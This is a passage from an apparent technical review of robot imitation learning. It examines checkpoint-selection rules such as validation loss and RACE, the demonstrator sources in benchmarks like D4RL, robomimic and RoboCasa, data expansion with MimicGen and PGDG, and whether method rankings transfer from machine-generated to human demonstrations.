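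*Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2021) sampled 1,000 configurations per environment and chose each setting's value by its average success rate among the better half of those configurations. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) tested each candidate configuration ten times during training and used only the highest of the ten average rewards in its search. Orsini and colleagues ranked their adversarial agents by the environment's reward, although the agents trained on a learned reward.

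Using the true reward to choose settings helps a lot on human data, because the agents that Orsini and colleagues trained on human demonstrations learned very little with most settings.

Testing checkpoints this way takes a long time on a physical robot. Mandlekar and colleagues tested 40 checkpoints from each training run that used low-dimensional observations, running 50 episodes per checkpoint. At 20 actions per second, a 400-step episode lasts 20 seconds, so repeating those 2,000 episodes on a real arm could take 11 hours for one run of one configuration, plus the time to put the objects back.

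### What robomimic's scores lose without the true reward

Mandlekar and colleagues measured how much their practice of reporting the best checkpoint raised success rates on two PH datasets. They compared it with two rules that need no test episodes: taking the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss (the training loss computed on held-out demonstrations) or the last checkpoint. The table gives success rates in percent.

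| Dataset and input | Learner | Lowest validation loss | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, low-dimensional | BC | 20.0 | 65.3 | 78.7 |
| Square, low-dimensional | BC-RNN | 7.3 | 74.0 | 84.0 |
| Transport, low-dimensional | BC | 0.0 | 11.3 | 17.3 |
| Transport, low-dimensional | BC-RNN | 4.0 | 59.3 | 71.3 |
| Square, images | BC | 20.6 | 44.7 | 62.0 |
| Square, images | BC-RNN | 35.3 | 64.7 | 82.0 |
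| Transport, images | BC | 16.0 | 38.7 | 55.3 |
| Transport, images | BC-RNN | 0.0 | 58.7 | 72.0 |

The reported drop of 10 to 100 percent from the best score depends heavily on the rule used to choose a checkpoint. Taking the last checkpoint lowers the score by 12 to 35 percent relative to the best, while choosing by validation loss lowers it by 57 to 100 percent.

Taking the last checkpoint may reduce success less than it appears to, because the best score is partly luck. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 74 percent for the last 20 checkpoints, and each was tested on 50 episodes, the highest of the 20 results would be about 85 percent on average. BC-RNN's 10-point gap on Square with low-dimensional input could therefore come entirely from picking the best of many noisy tests, but luck can't explain a fall from 84.0 to 7.3 percent.

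The rule for choosing a checkpoint can also change which method performs better. BC-RNN beats plain cloning in all four settings when both use the last or the best checkpoint. When checkpoints are chosen by validation loss, plain cloning does better on Square with low-dimensional input and on Transport with images.

Holding out more data didn't make validation loss a reliable way to choose checkpoints. When Mandlekar and colleagues held out 30 percent of the demonstrations instead of 10, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7 percent of the time on Square and 0.7 percent on Transport, while the best checkpoints reached 80.7 and 64.0 percent. Validation loss was usually lowest between epochs 100 and 300 (an epoch is a fixed number of training steps), but training with low-dimensional input lasted 2,000 epochs, and success often kept rising long after the loss began to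 worsen.

Mandlekar and colleagues held out no machine-generated episodes, so they had no validation loss to test for that data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that checkpoints are harder to choose with human data than with machine-generated data.

### Why a lower prediction error can mean a worse policy

*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) gives two general reasons why average prediction error misleads. A robot can correct some deviations from the demonstration but not others, and the average does not separate the two. The test also continues along the recorded path whatever the policy predicts, so good predictions lower the error even in situations the policy would never have reached.

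Suppose one policy matches a 100-step demonstration to within 0.01 at every step except step 50, where it is off by 1 and drops the object out of reach. Its mean squared error is about 0.010. Another policy is off by 0.2 at every step but keeps correcting itself and finishes the task. Its mean squared error is 0.04, four times as high, so choosing the policy with the lower validation error would select the one that fails.

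Pauses in human demonstrations can also make error on held-out recordings a misleading way to rank policies. In the earlier example, a person waits ten steps above a cube and then moves down at speed $m$. Over those eleven steps, a policy that never moves has a total absolute error of $m$, because it is wrong once, while a policy that moves down immediately has an error of $10m$. Ranking by this error would therefore place the policy that never moves above one that skips the pause and picks up the cube.

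Part of the rise in robomimic's validation loss may not reflect any change in the robot's movements. On human data, both cloning methods predict a mixture of bell curves, and their loss depends on the width of each curve as well as its center. For a single curve, leaving out the constant, a center that is off by 0.1 gives a loss of −1.8 if the predicted width is 0.1, but 8.6 if the width is 0.02. If the predicted widths become too narrow during training, the validation loss can therefore rise sharply even if the centers stay the same.

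When the robot runs, Mandlekar and colleagues replace the learned widths with a tiny fixed value, so overconfidence of this kind would raise the validation loss but barely change the robot's behavior. They didn't measure how much of the rise this overconfidence accounts for, and it could happen with demonstrations from any source.

### Checkpoint choice in the ACT re-run

Kang's re-run of ACT shows that the choice of checkpoint can change whether ACT's encoder appears to improve success. The table gives success rates in percent on Cube Transfer with human demonstrations. "Averaging" means temporal ensembling.

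| Code and training steps | Checkpoint rule | With encoder | Without encoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 10,000 | Final | 58.6 | 63.1 | −4.5 |
| Original, 10,000 | Validation loss | 38.3 | 61.1 | −22.7 |
| Original, 10,000 | Validation loss, with averaging | 35.9 | 72.4 | −36.5 |
| Original, 100,000 | Final | 78.8 | 74.5 | +4.4 |
| Original, 100,000 | Validation loss | 70.4 | 74.5 | −4.1 |
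| nanoACT, 10,000 | Final | 66.0 | 59.8 | +6.2 |
| nanoACT, 10,000 | Validation loss | 60.0 | 49.6 | +10.4 |

In the original code at 10,000 steps, the encoder's measured effect changes from −4.5 to −36.5 points without retraining. At 100,000 steps, the sign of the effect depends on which checkpoint is chosen.

The validation loss is the prediction error alone for policies without the encoder, but also includes the penalty on the latent for policies with it. The nanoACT runs don't support blaming this difference for the encoder's apparent harm, because choosing checkpoints by validation loss hurt the policies without an encoder more (10 points against 6). The penalty mostly fell during those runs, so including it usually led to a later checkpoint than prediction error alone would have. This may have helped the policies with an encoder by avoiding checkpoints that were too early.

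The original-code results come from three training runs per policy and the nanoACT results from six, and success varied widely between runs. These results show that the rule can change the measured effect a lot, but not that it consistently favors one side.

The row with averaging also uses 128 starting positions, while the others use 512. Kang compared both ways of executing actions on the same 128 positions and found that averaging raised success by 15.6 points without the encoder and lowered it by 3.6 points with the encoder. The difference on those positions must therefore have been about −17 points before averaging, and averaging widened it by 19 points rather than the 14 found by comparing the table's rows.

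Choosing by validation loss did not raise average success above that of the final checkpoint in any of the six matched cases in the table. It lowered success by between 0 and 20 points, or at most 35 percent in relative terms. In robomimic, the same rule lowered success by at least 45 percent compared with the last checkpoint. The drop may be smaller here partly because ACT predicts no widths, so the kind of overconfidence described above can't affect its validation loss. The tasks, networks and training lengths also differ.

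Zhao and colleagues chose checkpoints by validation loss when they measured ACT's drop in performance from scripted to human demonstrations. If choosing this way lowers performance more on human data than on scripted data, it would have exaggerated the drop. Kang's scripted results all use final checkpoints, so we can't tell from them whether it does.

### Selection rules that need no test episodes

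According to Orsini and colleagues, *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) studies how to choose settings when the reward isn't available for that purpose. It covers imitation with and without practice in the environment, using datasets of tens of trajectories. Mandlekar and colleagues, whose human datasets contain hundreds of trajectories, consider their study complementary to this one and agree that the choice of settings matters a great deal.

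RACE, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, ranks checkpoints by comparing their predictions with a small set of successful recordings. For each recorded observation, it finds similar observations in the set and measures how much the recorded actions differ from one another. A chosen quantile of those differences becomes a tolerance $\eta$. If the policy's prediction differs from the recorded action by $\delta$, the step gets the score

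$$p=\exp\!\big(-\max(\delta/\eta-1,\;0)\big)$$

Any deviation within the tolerance therefore scores 1. The method calculates such scores separately for groups of actions, such as translation and rotation, and combines them in a way that gives more weight to the lowest. It then multiplies the step scores together as the recording goes on and averages the running product:

$$C_t=p_1p_2\cdots p_t,\qquad S=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_t$$

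In the example of the dropped object, suppose the tolerance is 0.25 throughout and there is one group of actions. The policy that is always off by 0.2 scores 1.0. The other policy fails at step 50, where its step score is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, and its running product stays at that value to the end. Its overall score is about 0.52, so the ranking is now correct.

The tolerance suits human data where people vary harmlessly, because it is wide there, and where they all do the same thing, because it is narrow there. It could fail where people use distinct strategies. In the earlier obstacle example, the recorded actions of −1 and +1 differ by 2. With a tolerance of 2, a prediction of 0 is within range of both, so the policy that drives into the obstacle gets a perfect score. For robots controlled by joint velocity, Kim and colleagues compare only actions from the same recording, which would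 avoid this problem but also ignore differences between operators.

They tested the method on eight simulated DexMimicGen tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. Each rule used ten successful trajectories, which were held-out demonstrations, recordings of a trained policy, or recordings of a policy with added noise. The table shows the correlation between each rule's ranking and the ranking by actual success, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Off-manifold norm, an earlier rule by Pan and colleagues, measures how far a prediction falls outside the range of actions experts took in nearby states.

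| Rule | Held-out demonstrations | Policy recordings | Noisy policy recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | −0.10 | −0.47 |
| Mean squared error | −0.22 | −0.06 | 0.30 |
| Off-manifold norm | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

RACE has the highest correlation in every column, but its lead over validation loss on held-out demonstrations is uncertain because the 95 percent interval for validation loss there runs from 0.01 to 0.93, which includes RACE's score. RACE's top choice was the best checkpoint in 44 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for validation loss and about 8 percent for a random pick. Its top five included the best checkpoint in 95 percent of runs, so RACE is more useful for drawing up a shortlist.

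The rules differ more in how a change in the validation data affects them. For the same checkpoints, validation loss is a moderately good guide when measured on demonstrations but a misleading one when measured on noisy recordings. Confirming that it works with one source of recordings therefore doesn't show that it will work with another. Switching between human and scripted recordings might have a similar effect, but these tests don't include that comparison.

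Kim and colleagues also report that RACE's rankings correlate positively with success on physical robots. The method still uses some information about success, because someone has to confirm that each reference recording completed the task, but this takes far less work than testing every checkpoint. The quantile and the number of similar observations are also settings, and choosing them by how well the rankings match measured success would require the true reward.

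### Settings tuned on one kind of demonstration

Fu and colleagues tried to limit the use of the true reward in D4RL by designating some tasks for tuning and others for evaluation. They did this because tuning in the simulator overstates how well a method would perform where such testing is impractical. On the Adroit hand, researchers may tune on the pen and door tasks and should then report results on the hammer and ball tasks without further tuning. The same split applies to the human, cloned and expert sets. For their own baselines, Fu and colleagues used default settings wherever possible.

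For human data, the split's evaluation tasks were too hard to show whether settings had transferred well. Across the ten methods in the original results, the highest score was 4.4 on the human hammer set and 0.2 on the human ball set. On the pen task, where tuning is allowed, scores ranged from about −3 to 69. The published split also leaves out FrankaKitchen, D4RL's other source of human demonstrations.

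D4RL's rule tests whether settings carry over between tasks when the kind of demonstrator stays the same. Robomimic has some evidence on whether they carry over between kinds of demonstrator, because Mandlekar and colleagues tuned most methods separately for each kind of dataset and ended up with different settings. For BCQ with low-dimensional input, they used the perturbation actor for MG data but not for human data. Turning it on for human data reduced success on Lift PH from 100 to 72 percent and caused the collapse on Can PH described earlier.

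The BC-RNN setting chosen for machine-generated (MG) data predicts a single action, while the one chosen for human data predicts a mixture of actions. With low-dimensional input, using the MG setting on demonstrations from one skilled operator (PH) lowered success by only 2 points on both Square and Transport. On demonstrations from six people of mixed skill (MH), it lowered success by 20 points on Square and 38 on Transport. With images, it lowered success by 15 points on Square MH and 1 on Transport MH, and slightly raised it on both PH sets. A setting chosen on machine-generated data can therefore work well for one skilled operator's demonstrations but much worse for those from a group of mixed skill.

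These tests changed one setting and kept the others at the values tuned for human data. Using all the MG settings together might do worse, or the settings might partly compensate for each other.

Tuning is unlikely to explain why cloning does better on human data than on MG. Mandlekar and colleagues compared the two sources on Lift and Can. They tuned the MG settings on those same tasks but the human settings on Square and Transport, which gave MG the advantage.

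For adversarial imitation, Orsini and colleagues found that the best reward formula and discriminator settings changed with the demonstrator. They conclude that testing only on synthetic demonstrations may produce algorithms that do poorly on human ones. They measured the changes in ranking on two tasks, but they didn't test this conclusion directly by tuning a method on expert demonstrations alone and then training it unchanged on human ones.

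Another of their results suggests that the problem may be manageable. They combined the best value of each setting across all ten tasks into one configuration and used it for every task, adjusting only the discriminator's learning rate and the scaling of observations. It performed very competitively. However, the tasks with human demonstrations had influenced the choice of configuration. Scaling observations could also greatly help or hurt performance depending on the task, and nobody could have known which without the true reward.

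To test directly whether the usual practice of developing methods on machine-generated demonstrations causes part of the drop in performance on human ones, one could tune a method once on Can MG and once on Can PH, then train it on both datasets with each set of settings. Reporting the last checkpoint would avoid using the true reward to choose one. The practice would be partly responsible for the drop if the MG settings did much worse than the PH settings on the human data but about equally well on MG.

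## Which demonstrators current benchmarks use

Researchers who test a method on a public benchmark also adopt its choice of demonstrators. The table below covers D4RL, robomimic and several other simulated benchmarks. Meta-World has 50 tasks for a robot arm at a table, and ManiSkill2 has tasks with objects of varied shapes. LIBERO has 130 tasks for robots that learn one task after another, and OGBench is for offline reinforcement learning with many possible goals. RoboCasa simulates home kitchens, and *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) extends it to 365 tasks.

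| Benchmark | Who or what produced the demonstrations | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL, Maze2D | Planner with a hand-written controller | 1 to 4 million steps per dataset |
| D4RL, AntMaze | Trained walking policy that follows a planner's waypoints | 1 million steps per dataset |
| D4RL, walking robots | Random and reinforcement-learned policies | 100,930 to 2 million steps per dataset |
| D4RL, Adroit | People, a fine-tuned policy, and a mixture of human data and an imitating policy | 25 human trajectories per task; 500,000 or 1 million steps in each other set |
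| D4RL, FrankaKitchen | People | 3,680 or 136,950 steps per dataset |
| D4RL, traffic (Flow) | Hand-designed model of drivers, or random actions | 1 million steps per dataset |
| D4RL, driving (CARLA) | Hand-written controllers | 100,000 and 2 million steps |
| robomimic | People, and checkpoints of a reinforcement learning agent | 200 or 300 human demonstrations in most sets; 1,500 and 3,900 machine-generated |
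| Meta-World | Scripted controllers, one per task | No fixed set; users record their own |
| ManiSkill2 | Planners, controllers and reinforcement-learned policies | Over 4 million frames |
| LIBERO | People | 50 demonstrations per task |
| RoboCasa (2024) | People, with software expansion | About 100,000 demonstrations |
| RoboCasa365 (2026) | People, with software expansion for 60 tasks | 55,000 human, about 600,000 generated |
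| OGBench | Scripted controllers for handling objects, trained policies for walking | 1 million steps or more in a typical dataset |

Only 7 of D4RL's 42 datasets consist of human demonstrations, and those 7 hold less than 1 percent of its recorded steps. Human data is much more common in benchmarks used mainly for imitation, such as LIBERO and RoboCasa. Researchers have therefore developed imitation and offline reinforcement learning methods on data from different demonstrators. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested their 2026 offline method on D4RL and OGBench. The difference between a cloning paper's results on LIBERO and an offline reinforcement learning paper's results on OGBench reflects the demonstrators as well as the methods.

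The RoboCasa datasets mix human and machine-generated demonstrations, which makes them hard to label as either. According to *ROVER* (2025), which used the original release, four people recorded 50 demonstrations for each single-skill task with a 3D mouse. Even if they recorded 50 for each of the 30 tasks, that would be only about 1,500 of the 100,000 demonstrations. In RoboCasa365, people recorded about 8 percent of the demonstrations but more than a quarter of the hours, because the generated ones cover only short, single-skill tasks.

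### How MimicGen expands human demonstrations

Both RoboCasa releases use software that Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues introduced in *MimicGen* (2023). They suspected that large human datasets mostly repeat the same few movements in different places. An operator picks up a mug in much the same way wherever it stands on the counter, so a program could adapt one recording to the mug's new position instead of having the operator record another.

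For most MimicGen tasks, one person recorded ten demonstrations. MimicGen cuts each demonstration into segments, one for each object the robot interacts with. In a coffee-making task, the robot might grasp the pod in one segment and insert it into the machine in the next. A person has to specify the order of the segments in advance, and the software detects where each one ends.

To make a new demonstration, the simulator places the objects somewhere else. At the start of each subtask, MimicGen reads the object's position and orientation, picks a recorded segment and moves it with the object:

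$$G'_t = O'\,O^{-1}\,G_t$$

Here $G_t$ is the gripper's target position and orientation at step $t$ of the recording, $O$ is the object's position and orientation when the recorded segment began, and $O'$ is the object's position and orientation in the new scene. All three are matrices, so the formula handles rotation too. If the person approached a mug's handle and the new mug is turned 90 degrees, the approach also turns 90 degrees and still reaches the handle.

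The gripper is usually not where the moved segment begins, so MimicGen adds a short straight-line movement to get it there. The robot then follows the segment one target at a time and opens or closes the gripper when the person did. After the last subtask, MimicGen keeps the episode only if the task succeeded, and it repeats the process until it has 1,000 successes. On one version of Gear Assembly, only 8.2 percent of attempts succeeded, so 1,000 demonstrations took about 12,000 attempts.

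### Which human traits survive

Each copied segment keeps the person's timing almost unchanged. If one of the ten source demonstrations has a ten-step pause above a cube, every copy of that segment has the same pause. A copy would also keep a fumbled grasp followed by a second try, as long as it still completed the task. Expanding the dataset therefore doesn't average out an operator's habits.

Datasets generated by MimicGen mostly lack differences between people, because one operator usually supplied all the source demonstrations. They can also lose some of the variety in that operator's demonstrations. In the Gear Assembly dataset, more than 850 of the 1,000 generated demonstrations came from 3 of the 10 source recordings. MimicGen tried all ten about equally often, but some were much more likely to succeed when adapted to new object positions.

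The generated data may also lose the link between the scene and a person's choice. If an operator always passes an obstacle on the closer side, the observation determines the choice. But if MimicGen picks segments at random, left and right can both follow the same observation, which creates a conflict that the human data did not contain. MimicGen can also pick segments by the positions of the objects, which would reduce this problem. Mandlekar and colleagues found that the selection rule mattered on some tasks, but they didn't report whether such conflicts were the reason.

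No person demonstrated the straight-line connecting movements. They lasted 5 steps in simulation, but on a physical robot the researchers used 50 in total for safety. Policies trained on the physical robot's generated data succeeded in only 36 percent of trials at stacking blocks and 14 percent at making coffee. The researchers suspect that the longer movements partly caused these low success rates, because the camera image contains little information about what the robot should do during them.

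### Equal numbers of generated and human demonstrations

*MimicGen* compares policies trained on human and generated demonstrations. On several tasks, BC-RNN was trained from camera images on either 200 human demonstrations or 200 generated from 10 human ones. Success rates were similar in most cases. On Square, the project website reports 84 percent with human data and 79 percent with generated data. If each score came from 150 test episodes, the gap is about one standard error, too small to show that either source was better.

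This result suggests that the other 190 human demonstrations added little on these tasks. It doesn't mean that a machine demonstrates as well as a person, because the generated movements are human movements in new places. More source demonstrations sometimes helped. When the researchers expanded 10, 50 or 200 human demonstrations of Square and Three Piece Assembly, success rates differed by 2 to 21 percentage points. They call these differences modest, but 21 points is larger than many of the gaps between competing methods.

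The operator's skill seemed to matter less after expansion. Policies had comparable success whether their training data was expanded from ten demonstrations by a better operator or ten by a worse one. In robomimic, however, replacing 100 "better" demonstrations of Square with 100 "worse" ones lowered BC-RNN's success rate by 27 points. The project website suggests that quality may matter less when there is a lot of data. Discarding failed attempts may also help, since it removes clumsy movements that no longer work in a new position.

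Nasiriany and colleagues found a less favorable result in RoboCasa365. They first trained GR00T N1.5, a large NVIDIA robot model, on 30,000 human demonstrations of 300 tasks, either alone or together with the generated demonstrations. They then trained it further on 50 or 500 human demonstrations of each target task. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Target tasks | Human only, then 50 | Human and generated, then 50 | Human only, then 500 | Human and generated, then 500 |
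|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-skill | 57.0 | 56.9 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| Several skills, in first stage | 28.7 | 25.4 | 41.2 | 40.6 |
| Several skills, new | 32.3 | 22.7 | 44.0 | 42.1 |

Adding about 600,000 generated demonstrations never helped, and with 50 target demonstrations it lowered success on the new tasks by almost 10 points. Nasiriany and colleagues point to the uneven quality of the generated data. But the generated demonstrations cover only single-skill tasks, and in the 50-demonstration case success hardly changed on those tasks and fell on longer ones. This pattern would also fit a simpler explanation, that the generated data took up training time that could have gone to a wider range of tasks. Because one dataset was so much larger than the other, the experiment can't separate the effect of data quality from the effect of the task mix.

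### Starting from one demonstration

Shifting a recorded path to match an object's new position works poorly when success depends on exact timing. *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two arms flipping a large cardboard box in under half a second. If the box starts slightly to one side, a hand following the shifted path can touch it a moment too early or late, and the controller has no time to correct the error. *DexMimicGen*, a 2025 system that extends MimicGen to robots with two arms and dexterous hands, also shifts recorded paths this way.

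The PGDG method starts from a single human demonstration and moves it to new object positions, as MimicGen does. It then varies the movement for each position by describing the robot's actions with a small number of control points and drawing random values for them. It runs the resulting movements in a physics simulator and keeps only the movements that complete the task.

PGDG scores each successful movement by how far it strays from the demonstration. The highest scores go to movements that stray a moderate distance and recover, because those that stay very close add little and those that stray very far are close to failure. A second filter removes near-duplicates. The method then shifts its random draws toward the control points of the movements it kept and repeats the process five times. Finally, it picks the riskiest moments in the dataset and searches for better actions there, checking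 that the whole episode still succeeds.

In simulation, ACT trained on PGDG's data succeeded in 78 to 97 percent of episodes on four two-armed tasks, compared with 38 to 70 percent when trained on data that had only been moved. On the physical robot, success at the fast box flip rose from 35 to 82 percent. Each score comes from only 40 episodes, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

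This data preserves less of the human's behavior. The overall strategy stays, but pauses and small timing errors can change because PGDG redraws the movement. Dai and colleagues note that PGDG searches only near the demonstration, so it inherits any poor strategy and can't discover a different one. PGDG also adds recoveries, which a skilled operator rarely needs to demonstrate. The main experiments show that PGDG expands a recording better than simply moving it does, but they don't include a policy trained on an equal number of human demonstrations, so we can't tell from them how PGDG's data compares with human data.

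### The case for machine demonstrators

The most obvious argument for scripted demonstrations is that they take less human time to collect. The dataset for RT-1, one of the robot policies in the ALOHA comparison, took several people almost a year and a half to collect. A script can run overnight, and anyone with the code can record the same demonstrations again or add to them later. Once the original operators have left, a human dataset can only be extended with new operators, who will behave differently.

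Machine demonstrators also let researchers change one property of the demonstrations and hold the rest constant. Several experiments described earlier depended on this, including Kang's coin flip between two handover heights and the delays that Pan and colleagues added to a trained policy. Fu and colleagues partly used the same principle to build D4RL. In its Maze2D tasks, the planner sends a simulated ball to random goals, so no recording needs to contain the shortest path to the test goal. A learner has to join pieces of several recordings.

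Zhang and colleagues used this control to test exploration. They made a toy problem in which actions in six crescent-shaped regions earn a reward, and removed all examples of the two best regions from the dataset to see whether a policy trained on the rest would find them through practice. Researchers would rarely know so exactly what is missing from a set of human demonstrations.

The MimicGen study used expansion to change the robot instead, replaying the same human demonstrations of Square on four different arms. The replays succeeded 38 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the arm, but the trained policies all succeeded 80 to 91 percent of the time. Human operators would usually have to record new demonstrations for each arm, and their behavior could change too.

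People can also follow instructions, like the robomimic operator who threw half the cans out of reach. But a person can't record two demonstrations that differ only in a hesitation of exactly ten steps.

### Do rankings carry over to human data?

The main objection to machine demonstrations is that the method that performs best on them may not perform best on human ones. Fu and colleagues warned in 2020 that benchmarks built on data from reinforcement-learned policies could give a misleading sense of progress. In their own tests, existing methods did best on this kind of data, which they expected because researchers had mostly developed the methods on it.

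Their results for the Adroit pen task show how much a ranking can change. The table gives normalized scores for cloning and four offline methods. AWR imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with better outcomes. BEAR keeps its policy close to the recorded actions while maximizing estimated value.

| Method | Pen, human | Pen, expert policy |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 68.9 | 114.9 |
| CQL | 37.5 | 107.0 |
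| Behavioral cloning | 34.4 | 85.1 |
| AWR | 12.3 | 111.0 |
| BEAR | −1.0 | 105.9 |

All four offline methods beat cloning on the expert data, but AWR and BEAR score well below it on the human data. BCQ scores highest on both. The expert set is much larger, which could again explain the change, and scores on the other three human sets are too low to show whether it does.

Among the six methods tested on Robomimic's Can task, 6 of the 15 pairs reverse order between the machine-generated data and the multi-human data. In four of those pairs, BCQ loses the lead it had on machine-generated data, and in the other two, the hierarchical methods HBC and IRIS overtake plain cloning. No pair reverses between the two human datasets, one from a single skilled operator and the other from six operators of mixed skill, although three methods tie at 100 percent on one of them. The ranking was therefore more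 stable between the human datasets than between human and machine-generated data. As with the success rates, differences in dataset size and share of failures may be part of the reason.

The ranking of learning methods doesn't always change with the type of demonstrator. In the ALOHA simulation, ACT came first and BeT second at transferring the cube with both scripted and human data, although the other three methods succeeded too rarely for any reversal to be visible. In adversarial imitation, the best reward formula did change with the demonstrator, but this was seen on only two tasks with human demonstrations.

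No systematic study appears to exist. All of these comparisons come from research with another aim, and each covers a handful of methods on one or two informative tasks. RoboCasa365 would allow a broader test of machine expansion, because it has both human and generated demonstrations for 60 tasks. Researchers could train several methods on 100 human demonstrations per task, train them separately on 100 generated ones, and compare how the methods rank. To test scripted or reinforcement-learned demonstrators in the same way, they would first have to build controllers or train policies that can do the tasks.
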